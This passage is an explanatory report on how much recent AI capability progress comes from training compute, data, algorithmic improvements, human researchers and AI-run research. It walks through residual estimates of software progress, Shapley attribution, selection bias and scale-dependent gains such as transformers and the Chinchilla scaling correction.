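# How much recent AI progress comes from AI-run research, and how much from compute, data and human researchers

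## What drives capability gains and what attribution means

Each new generation of AI models outperforms the last, usually because the company behind it has used more chips, prepared better training data and found more efficient training methods all at once. Attributing a gain means dividing it among its causes. Forecasters have long been interested in attribution because a cause that is about to run short, such as money for chips, cannot drive much more progress. Attribution became more pressing when companies began using their own models to build the next ones, which could create an improvement loop in which a better model speeds up the research that produces the next better model.

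By late 2026 the companies describe this help as very large. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says AI writes roughly 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a similar share for Anthropic. At both companies, AI agents, meaning models that work through a task by running programs and responding to the results, now help with experiments too. But the other inputs have also grown. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher is rising, but notes that the company's available computing power has also grown significantly. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, and both have kept hiring.

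When a new model is much better than the old one, outsiders cannot easily check how much of the gain came from compute, data, human researchers or AI-run research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published the closest outside look so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

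### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers, starting with pretraining. The company runs an enormous body of text and code through the network and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions of what comes next. In post-training, the company then trains the network on examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning. The network attempts tasks with a checkable result, such as repairing a faulty program, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. Engineers build artificial workplaces, called environments, for these attempts. Throughout training, staff evaluate the model on benchmarks (standard sets of questions and tasks) and look for unsafe behaviour.

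Full training runs are expensive, so researchers first test their ideas in trial runs, typically on much smaller models. Ideas that work there go through larger trials and then into what OpenAI calls a core training run. This work also requires writing tests, building infrastructure and catching bugs, and OpenAI notes that a failure at any of these points can hold up the whole process.

All of this uses compute, or computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. *Training compute* goes into the run that produces the released model. *Experiment compute* goes into other trial runs and tests. *Research inference* is the compute used to run AI systems as research workers; "inference" means running a model after it has been trained. These uses compete for the same chips with one another and with the large business of answering customers. Chan,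 Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track how compute is split among these uses, because internal inference may take up more of the total as AI systems take over research work.

*Data* covers everything the network trains on, from web text to post-training environments, as well as the work of filtering and mixing that material. Much of it is now synthetic, meaning that other models generated it. *Algorithms* are the methods, which include the network's architecture, the rule that updates its weights, and the recipe for post-training. The computation that one model uses to write training text for its successor doesn't fit well into any of the categories above. It is best counted as part of the resources that went into the data, and an analyst who leaves it out will underestimate what it took to build the successor.

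### Measuring a gain

Researchers have to measure a capability gain before they can divide it among its causes. A single benchmark is a poor measure because models soon score close to the maximum, which makes them hard to tell apart. A *capability index* is a single score fitted to many benchmarks. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores about 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a confidence range of roughly 152 to 158.

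Index points are hard to interpret on their own, so researchers often translate a gain into how much more compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new score. *Software progress* is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, due to better algorithms, data and training methods. If a score took 9 units of training compute last year and takes 3 this year, software progress was threefold. Many writers call this "algorithmic progress", which Epoch AI considers a bit of a misnomer because better data also counts towards it.

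*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from software progress. If a company uses four times as much training compute as a year ago and its software is three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 4 × 3 = 12 times. Because the factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Since log 12 = log 4 + log 3, this method assigns about 56% of the growth to training compute and 44% to software.

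That sum works only if the software is three times as efficient in runs of every size. Some changes are *scale-dependent improvements*, whose benefit grows with the amount of training compute. A new architecture might save little compute in a small run and a great deal in a large one. Part of the gain then comes from the design and the growth in compute together, and can't be divided between them.

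The experimental way to assign credit is *ablation*, which means removing or reversing one component, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how far performance falls. To learn what a new data filter contributed, a company can train the same model with the same compute on unfiltered data and compare the scores. A year of AI help is harder to remove than a filter because it is spread over thousands of small decisions.

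### Dividing the credit in two steps

Anything that improves the finished model does so through training, so the first step in attributing a gain is to divide it among training compute, data and algorithms. The second step is to divide the credit for better data and algorithms among the human researchers, AI systems and experiment compute that produced them.

Listing AI-run research beside compute and data as one more input counts the same gain twice, once under what changed and once under who changed it. Suppose that a new model scores 12 points above the old one, and that ablations trace 5 of the points to training compute, 4 to data and 3 to algorithms. Suppose also that AI agents discovered the filtering rule behind half of the data gain. Adding a separate entry of 2 points for AI research would bring the total to 14, because those 2 points are already included in the data gain.

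The scheme does not quite separate AI's contribution from that of compute, because AI systems can also raise training compute by getting more computation out of the same chips. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and its model Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Such work counts as extra training compute in step one, so an analyst who looks for AI's contribution only in data and algorithms will miss it.

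A bigger difficulty with step two is that the producers of software progress depend on each other. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there would be nothing worth running. Software progress would stop if either were removed entirely, so in that sense each deserves all of the credit. A usable question therefore has to specify a comparison, such as what would have happened with last year's amount of experiment compute, or with no AI systems at all.

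Even then, the shares need not add up to 100%. Economists measure the strength of an input by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in output when the input rises by 1%. Suppose research labour (human and AI together) and experiment compute each have an elasticity of 0.5, so that research output is the square root of their product. If both quadruple, output also quadruples, from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. If only compute had quadrupled, output would have reached just 2, so two-thirds of the gain depends on the growth in labour. By the same calculation, two-thirds depends on the growth in compute. The shares total 133% because the growth of each input increased the effect of the other's growth. Using logarithms would split the credit evenly here, but it would hide that interaction.

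### AI assistance and AI-run experimentation

"AI did the research" can describe very different arrangements. OpenAI classifies its agents' work using an Epoch AI taxonomy that divides AI research and development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing them, and communicating the findings. In *AI assistance*, an AI system does some of this work within an experiment that a person chose, such as writing the code, watching the run for crashes and plotting the results. In *AI-run experimentation*, an AI system proposes or selects experiments, runs them and acts on the results. The two differ most clearly in whether a person or an AI system picks the next experiment after a result arrives.

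Chan and colleagues describe automation as a matter of degree, from an AI system that only suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage. A hypothesis generator is an odd fit for the low end of that range because it contributes to the most creative part of the work. But it is still assisting people if they choose among its suggestions and test them.

Companies' reporting scales do not quite follow this line either. Anthropic grades its research and development work on another Epoch AI scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The task may be a research project or a software repair, so a high share of work at AL4 is compatible with people choosing every experiment.

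### Three questions that people confuse

Much of the public argument about AI's role in AI progress mixes up three questions: how much of the work AI did, how much of the gain would be missing without it, and whether progress is speeding up. A small example can separate them.

A person designs an experiment, and an AI system writes all the code for it. The experiment succeeds, and the company adopts the improvement. Without the AI system, the person would have written the code and run the same experiment a week later.

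The AI system did 100% of the coding but a smaller share of the whole experiment, since a person had the idea. Without the system, the improvement would have come a week later. A month on, the company would have the same improvement either way, so the gain missing without the system would be zero. But if the company settled the design of its next model during that week, the delay would have kept the improvement out of that model. The size of the missing gain therefore depends on when one measures it. A single experiment can't be used to tell whether progress is speeding up.

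If the AI system saves a week on every experiment, the cycle falls from five weeks to four, and a researcher can run 13 experiments a year instead of about 10, provided there is experiment compute for the extra three. If the chips are already busy, the finished code waits in a queue and the saving disappears. If there are chips to spare, progress speeds up in the year the AI system arrives. The next year, with the same saving, the researcher runs 13 experiments again, so progress is still faster than it would be without AI but is no longer speeding up. Progress can also speed up without AI, for instance because the company doubled its chips. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR asked separately whether the growth of Anthropic's capabilities had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

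Another weakness of measuring AI's share of the work is that AI changes what work a company does. Anthropic describes staff using Claude for exploratory tools and long-deferred repairs that nobody would otherwise have attempted. If people do the same 100 tasks as before and AI systems do 900 extra ones that would otherwise have been left undone, AI's share of the work is 90%, but the gain from those 900 tasks could be large or close to nothing.

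*Uplift*, meaning how many times more work a researcher produces with AI than without it, avoids some of this trouble. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this strictly (Mythos is an Anthropic model). An uplift of 4 would mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one with no AI assistance in which every technical employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

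A *progress multiplier* is how many times faster progress runs with AI help than without it. The term is ambiguous unless it is clear whether it covers only software progress or all progress, including growth in training compute. Under the square-root rule above, an uplift of 4 with no extra experiment compute only doubles the speed of software progress. Suppose that without AI help, training compute would have grown fourfold in a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute would have grown 12-fold. Doubling the speed of software progress makes the software gain ninefold, so effective compute grows 36-fold, which is about 1.4 times as fast on the logarithmic scale. The same AI help therefore has an uplift of 4 and a progress multiplier of 2 for software progress or about 1.4 for all progress.

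## Separating training compute from software progress

The effect of AI help on overall progress depends on how much of the growth in effective compute comes from software. Estimating that share requires the yearly growth in both training compute and software efficiency. Analysts can estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. They can't calculate software efficiency this way, so they infer it from the part of the capability gain that training compute doesn't explain.

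### Software progress as a residual

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write *T* for training compute and *A* for software efficiency, so that effective compute is *A* × *T*. The usual assumption is that capability depends only on the product of *A* and *T*, and rises by the same amount each time that product doubles:

*C* = *k* × ln(*A* × *T*) + constant = *k* × ln *A* + *k* × ln *T* + constant

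Here *C* is the score on a capability index, and *k* is the number of points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Growth in *A* and growth in *T* therefore add to the score separately. An analyst who knows *k* can calculate how many points the growth in training compute should have added, subtract them from the observed gain, and attribute the rest to software.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with a scale fitted to 38 benchmarks and 179 models, on which the best models gained about 0.55 points a year. They estimated *k* from models that differed in compute but not in software, using four models from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The models within each generation shared the same data and methods. The average slope was 0.168, so a fourfold increase in training compute adds 0.168 × ln 4, or about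 0.23 points. That leaves about 0.32 points a year for software. Matching that gain with the old software would have taken between six and seven times as much compute. Ho and colleagues subtracted the effect of compute model by model instead of from the overall trend, and arrived at about sixfold a year.

Economists have long measured technological progress in this way. In 1957 Robert Solow subtracted the contributions of labour and capital from the growth of American output and put the remainder down to technical change. The trouble with a Solow residual is that it contains everything the economist did not measure, along with any errors in the inputs that the economist did measure. The AI version has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies the method to the time people took over consulting, data-analysis and management tasks with help from different models.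 Compute accounts for about 56% of the time saved and the residual for 44%, but that residual includes the users' own learning as well as better software. (The match with the 56% in the fourfold-and-threefold example is a coincidence.)

The residual also depends on what the analyst counts as compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post from February 2026, gives the example of a company that runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed. When it buys more chips, new bottlenecks cut the figure to 40%, and its engineers then get it back to 60%. The engineers might fairly call that a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. But an outsider who assumed 60% all along has already included the gain in the growth of training compute, so multiplying that growth by the engineers' figure would count it twice. The post suggests that this kind of double counting may inflate a well-known guess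 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic progress runs at about fourfold a year.

### From yearly rates to shares

In the earlier example, training compute grew fourfold and software efficiency threefold, which gave compute 56% of the logarithmic growth. The training-compute figure is the less controversial of the two. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses 4.1-fold a year for notable models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about fivefold for the most compute-intensive ones. For software, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, offered a best guess in February 2026 of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Those rates give very different splits:

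| Software progress per year | Compute's share if training compute grows 4× | Compute's share if it grows 5× |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 67% | 70% |
| 3× | 56% | 59% |
| 10× | 38% | 41% |
| 50× | 26% | 29% |

Assuming fivefold rather than fourfold growth in training compute changes compute's estimated share of progress by about three percentage points, while using one end of Ho's interval for software rather than the other changes it by about 41. At Ho's best guess, software contributes more than compute, but a compute share of two-thirds is still just consistent with the interval.

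### When inputs reinforce each other

The shares of progress credited to compute and to software don't hold when the benefit of a software improvement depends on scale. Suppose that scaling up compute with an old training method adds 6 points to a model's score, using a new method at the old scale adds 2, and doing both adds 12. The extra 4 points come from the combination, so they can't be credited to compute or software alone.

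If the analyst adds compute first, compute gets 6 points and the new method gets the remaining 6. If the analyst adds the method first, the method gets 2 points and compute gets 10. The finished model gives no reason to prefer either order, because the company made both changes together.

The Shapley value settles this by averaging each input's contribution over all the orders. Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. Here, compute gets (6 + 10) / 2 = 8 points and the method gets (6 + 2) / 2 = 4, which add up to the full 12. With three inputs, the procedure is the same, but there are six orders to average over.

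The Shapley value is a sensible convention, but only a convention. A company that wants to know what it would have lost by keeping the old method needs the difference between 12 and 6, which is half of the gain, rather than the Shapley value of a third. The same ambiguity affects the measurement of efficiency itself. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) contrasts the extra compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 performance with the compute that 2024 algorithms would save in matching 2020 performance. The two factors are equal only if the saving doesn't depend on scale.

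### Growth over time

Later work most often starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), which predates the reasoning models that followed ChatGPT and covers only pretraining. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection. They started from a scaling law, a formula in which prediction error falls as a model gets more parameters (its adjustable numbers) and more training text. They then let each parameter and each word of text count for more each year, and fitted the yearly increase to the data.

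On their preferred version of the formula, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to threefold, with an interval of roughly 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. In the Epoch AI article, Ho lists a later calculation on updated data, which widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold without changing the central estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses the 8.4-month halving as its baseline for pretraining.

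The 2024 study yields two different estimates of compute's share of progress. Extended from 2014 to 2023, its software trend amounts to a saving in compute of about 22,000-fold, while physical training compute grew about a million-fold. The logarithmic method therefore attributes 58% of progress to compute. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for pairs of well-known models, which attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute and 5% to 40% to algorithms. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, for instance, larger models and larger datasets together accounted for about 81% of the improvement. The Shapley calculation divides a reduction in prediction error between two particular models, whereas the 58% comes from dividing the growth of effective compute along a trend, so the two estimates need not agree.

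"Compute" here includes the use of more data. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training text, so a bigger dataset counts as more compute. Only improvements in data quality count as software progress, and the method cannot separate them from better algorithms.

Ho's newer figure of tenfold a year is a judgement, not the output of a single calculation. It is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training, which the 2024 study left out. Ho surveyed estimates with central values from threefold to about twentyfold a year and found their error bars "almost comically wide", but thought it unlikely to be a coincidence that different approaches all gave several-fold yearly gains. One simple comparison supports the lower part of the range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test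 of academic knowledge, with the same amount of training compute, which implies a twofold to fivefold gain per year.

### Catching up with an earlier model

Estimates of software progress are much higher when they measure how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less training compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that score so far, then fits a line to the decline. The compute needed fell about 60-fold a year by a weighted average across score levels, and 16-fold by the median.

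Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese developer Qwen, came out about seven and a half months after the same developer's Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute, and was more capable. So catching up can happen very fast, but the yearly rates for individual score levels, which run from about twofold to 30,000-fold, are too scattered to take the average very literally. Ho gives an extreme example of how extrapolating from a few points can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over twelve months, that is an improvement of 5 to the power of 12, or about 244 million-fold.

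A follower, unlike a company at the frontier, can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and the compute used for the stronger model isn't counted in the small model's total. The follower also knows that the target is reachable. A company trying to build the most capable model in the world has no better model to copy, so 60-fold shouldn't be used in the formula for frontier growth, where it would cut compute's share to 25%. The range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year in *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore covers two different quantities, with considerable uncertainty about each. The catch-up rate is the one that matters for that paper's concern, which is whether limits on computing power could keep dangerous models out of reach.

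### Differences between models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and concluded that training compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

The analysis used a regression, a statistical fit, to relate each model's score to its training compute, release period and developer. The effect of the release period measures software progress that all developers share. The effect of the developer measures that company's "secret sauce", and the remainder is specific to the individual model. The analysis expressed scores as log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), so a gain near the top of the score range counts for more than the same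 gain in the middle. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.

The 80–90% figure comes from splitting up the *level* of the best model's score. Compute's share of that level was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model in the last. Compute accounts for more than all of the *gain* between those two models. The score rose by 2.5 log-odds, with contributions of +2.9 from compute, +0.7 from shared software progress, +0.3 from company advantages and −1.3 from model-specific factors. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half is specific to individual models.

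Most of the apparent conflict with Ho's estimate comes from the two frontier models being compared. Mertens and colleagues found that shared software progress was 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the older estimates and well within Ho's interval. The growth in compute, however, was unusual. On their figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B, whereas growth of four- or fivefold a year would have produced only a 32- to 56-fold increase over the full two and a half years of data. If training compute grew fourfold a year and software 3.5-fold, compute's logarithmic share would be about 53%. The 80–90% figure results mainly from comparing a modest training run with an enormous one, so it's a poor guide to how progress divides in a typical year.

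In the same dataset, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. So the paper's data support the view that compute drives progress at the frontier, and also that better software has greatly reduced the compute needed to match older capabilities.

### Undisclosed training compute

All of these calculations require an estimate of how much compute went into each model, and the leading companies have mostly stopped publishing that figure. Cunningham and colleagues describe the estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain, and they put training compute for those models first on their list of data for companies to release.

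Estimates of software progress in current models depend heavily on how much training compute the models used. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores about 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises about 6.5 points for each factor of *e* in compute, so a gain of 12 points corresponds to about 6.3 times as much effective compute. Outsiders cannot tell how Astra's training compute compared with Gemini 3 Pro's. If Astra used four times as much, its software was about 1.6 times as efficient. If it used the same amount, the whole 6.3-fold gain came from software. If it used ten times as much, its software was less efficient than Google's.

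Mertens and colleagues had to rely on third-party guesses of training compute for the large proprietary models. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 10 to the power of 27.6 FLOP, about 40 times the level of 10 to the power of 26 that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs have "likely exceeded". If the figure is ten times too high and the slope stays the same, 0.79 log-odds of the gain credited to compute should be credited to something else. The −1.3 they attribute to model-specific factors is suspicious. It would mean that GPT-4.5 made unusually poor use of its compute, but overestimating that compute would also produce a negative number like this. When Mertens and colleagues dropped the models with guessed figures, the best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, and compute's contribution to the frontier gain fell from +2.9 to +1.5, which was still the largest single contribution.

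Public prices for AI models don't isolate the effect of software progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites yearly falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold in the price of a fixed capability, but those falls also reflect cheaper hardware and companies' pricing decisions.

### Missing post-training compute

Even a good estimate of pretraining compute can miss much of the compute a company used to train a model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling post-training on a smaller model. Companies publish too little about post-training compute to work out a trend.

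Leaving out post-training compute can bias an estimate in either direction. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues excludes both post-training and its benefits, so it misses any software progress made there. Studies that use recent benchmark scores include the benefits but often not the compute. Suppose an old model used 10 units of compute in pretraining and almost none afterwards, while its successor used 10 units in pretraining and another 10 in post-training. An analyst who counts only pretraining sees no growth in compute and wrongly attributes the effect of doubling it to software.

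Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, make this worse because they also use more compute for each answer. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them for this reason. Including them made frontier progress look less dependent on scale, as one would expect if the data omit part of their compute. Because of this exclusion, the 80–90% result is also weak evidence about the period since late 2024, when reasoning models became the leading models. Ho cites an earlier estimate that the first reasoning models improved efficiency about tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks, as much as Ho's best guess for a whole year of progress.

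### Training aimed at benchmarks

Companies know which benchmarks people watch, and they can train on tasks that resemble them. A model's score then rises faster than its general ability, and since its training compute hasn't changed, the excess is counted in the residual. Ho considers this a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates, since models do generalise to some extent beyond what they trained on.

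Some evidence suggests that the rate of software progress varies a lot by subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. Mertens and colleagues likewise found more shared software progress on a mathematics benchmark (11-fold) than on MMLU-Pro (7.5-fold), and suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. Mathematics may also be easier to improve with better training because a program can check the answers. A single yearly rate for software progress therefore depends on how much mathematics is in the index.

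### Whether every company's software is equally good

The most damaging objection is to a statistical assumption in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, that software quality depends only on the date. This implies that any two companies training models in the same month have equally good algorithms and data, which is plainly false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this matters because companies decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small trials, so these amounts are related to software quality that the analyst can't see.

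If the companies with the best software also train on the most data, some of the software's benefit looks like a benefit of the data, and the estimate of software progress comes out too low. But a company with excellent software might not scale up because it is already ahead, while its rivals spend heavily to get similar results. Scale then looks less useful than it is, and the estimate comes out too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when software quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and at 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

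Whitfill suspects that the estimate is too high. In experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, the exponent for data, which measures how fast error falls as the dataset grows, is around 0.37, but in Ho and colleagues' fit it is around 0.04. Their method divides the yearly improvement by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the logarithmic rate of software progress nine times too high. If the correction held in full for software progress as a whole, the estimate would fall from 2.7-fold a year to about 12% a year, and compute's share of the growth would be around 93%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset, though Ho has since described the objection as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

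Later studies avoid part of this bias. Mertens and colleagues estimated a separate level of efficiency for each major company and found that some developers were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others, which confirms that the assumption of equal quality is badly wrong. They still found shared progress of about 3.5-fold a year, which makes a figure as low as 12% hard to believe. Their fix is incomplete because efficiency also varies among models from the same company, with those at the 90th percentile 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. The bias would return if a company gave its most promising recipe the largest budget, which could easily happen.

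The Rosetta Stone approach avoids the problem when it estimates the slope, since models within a Llama generation share the same recipe, but the estimate uses only twelve models. Llama 2 alone would give software progress of about fourfold a year and a compute share of 50%, while Llama 3.1 alone would give about twentyfold and 32%. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Whitfill would prefer that researchers run experiments in which they set how much compute each algorithm gets, rather than rely on the models companies release.

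## How much software progress comes from algorithms, data and scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT have run roughly the kind of experiments Whitfill would prefer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they trained old and new designs to try to account for the 22,000-fold compute saving that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the inventions they tested saved very little compute. Nearly all of the saving they could explain came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

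### Ablations on a small model

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a small model with 3.6 million parameters. It was a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with its predecessor, retuned the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the network), and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same prediction error.

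| Modern component | What it replaced | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, a rule for updating the weights | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.87× |
| Normalising signals before each block of the network | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to normalise | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
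| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

Multiplying these savings together overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer by reverting everything in the table except the optimiser (the first row). Multiplying the individual figures implies that it should need 3.43 times as much compute as the modern version, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They suspect that the parts of the older design suited one another, so an old part does more harm in a modern model than it did in its original setting. Multiplying the gains from any list of separately tested improvements risks the same mistake, whether people or AI systems found the improvements.

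Even with generous allowances for inventions they didn't test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a saving of less than 100-fold this way, far short of 22,000-fold.

### The move to transformers

Before transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text in order and keep a compressed memory of what came before. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP of training compute, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

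The gap widens because the two designs follow different scaling laws. Gundlach and colleagues fitted each with a formula of the form

*L* = 1.9 + *b* × *T*^(−α)

where *L* is the prediction error, *T* is training compute, *b* is a constant, and 1.9 is the error that they estimate no model could remove. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as compute grows. It is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If the transformer gets ten times as much compute, the LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much, to keep up. So the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

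The other change is in how developers divide compute between a bigger network and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into the network, so a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much difference this makes, but did not measure it. By their calculation, the two recommendations perform about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but at 2 × 10²³ FLOP the older one wastes nearly nine-tenths of the compute.

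At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the frontier in 2025, the extrapolated total saving relative to an LSTM is 21,400-fold. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of nearly 10. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 91% of the total, leaving a factor of about 2.5 for everything else. For the smaller runs of 2023, the total is 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year since 2012.

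These totals require a lot of extrapolation. Epoch AI's Anson Ho notes that the transformer runs stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10¹⁷, so the fitted lines have to hold across at least five more factors of ten. A revised version of the paper lowers the 2023 total to 3,360-fold. In it, Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or from 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year over eleven years. This range still assumes that the lines stay straight.

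The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and the same effort on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Earlier work on whether architecture affects the slope of the scaling curve is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found a steeper curve for transformers on speech, while Bansal and colleagues found little difference among several designs, including a transformer-LSTM hybrid. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of how large that advantage is at 10²³ FLOP.

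### Why a steeper curve looks like invention

On a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, transformers follow a steeper line than LSTMs. The lines are close together at low compute and spread apart as compute increases. The efficiency gain for a particular transformer is the horizontal distance from its point to the LSTM line, which shows how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match it.

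If research had stopped in 2018 and companies had only bought more chips, each year's best transformer would have used more compute, and an LSTM would have needed a growing multiple of that compute to match it. An analyst measuring efficiency against LSTMs would have recorded software progress every year, although nobody had discovered anything. The same analyst would have recorded none when measuring against 2018 transformers.

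Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, a type of transformer that uses only a few of its specialised parts for each word. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow when measured against ordinary transformers, because mixture-of-experts gives the same twofold efficiency gain at every size in their calculation.

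It is less clear how much this problem affects the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argued that their data include models from different years trained with similar amounts of compute, so the method should find no progress if the later models were no better. That is right in principle, but compute and release date rise together so closely in the data that the fit can't separate their effects well.

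*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the nonprofit research group Forethought, estimates that half of the measured progress on a logarithmic scale depended on growing compute. The extrapolation implies that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the saving between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. The other half of the progress comes almost entirely from the original switch to transformers.

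Forethought suspects that even this understates the role of scale. It cites two studies in which mixture-of-experts saves much more than twofold on compute. One estimates a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both find that the saving grows with compute, but their estimates of its size are inconsistent, since the larger saving is at the smaller scale.

### The case for data

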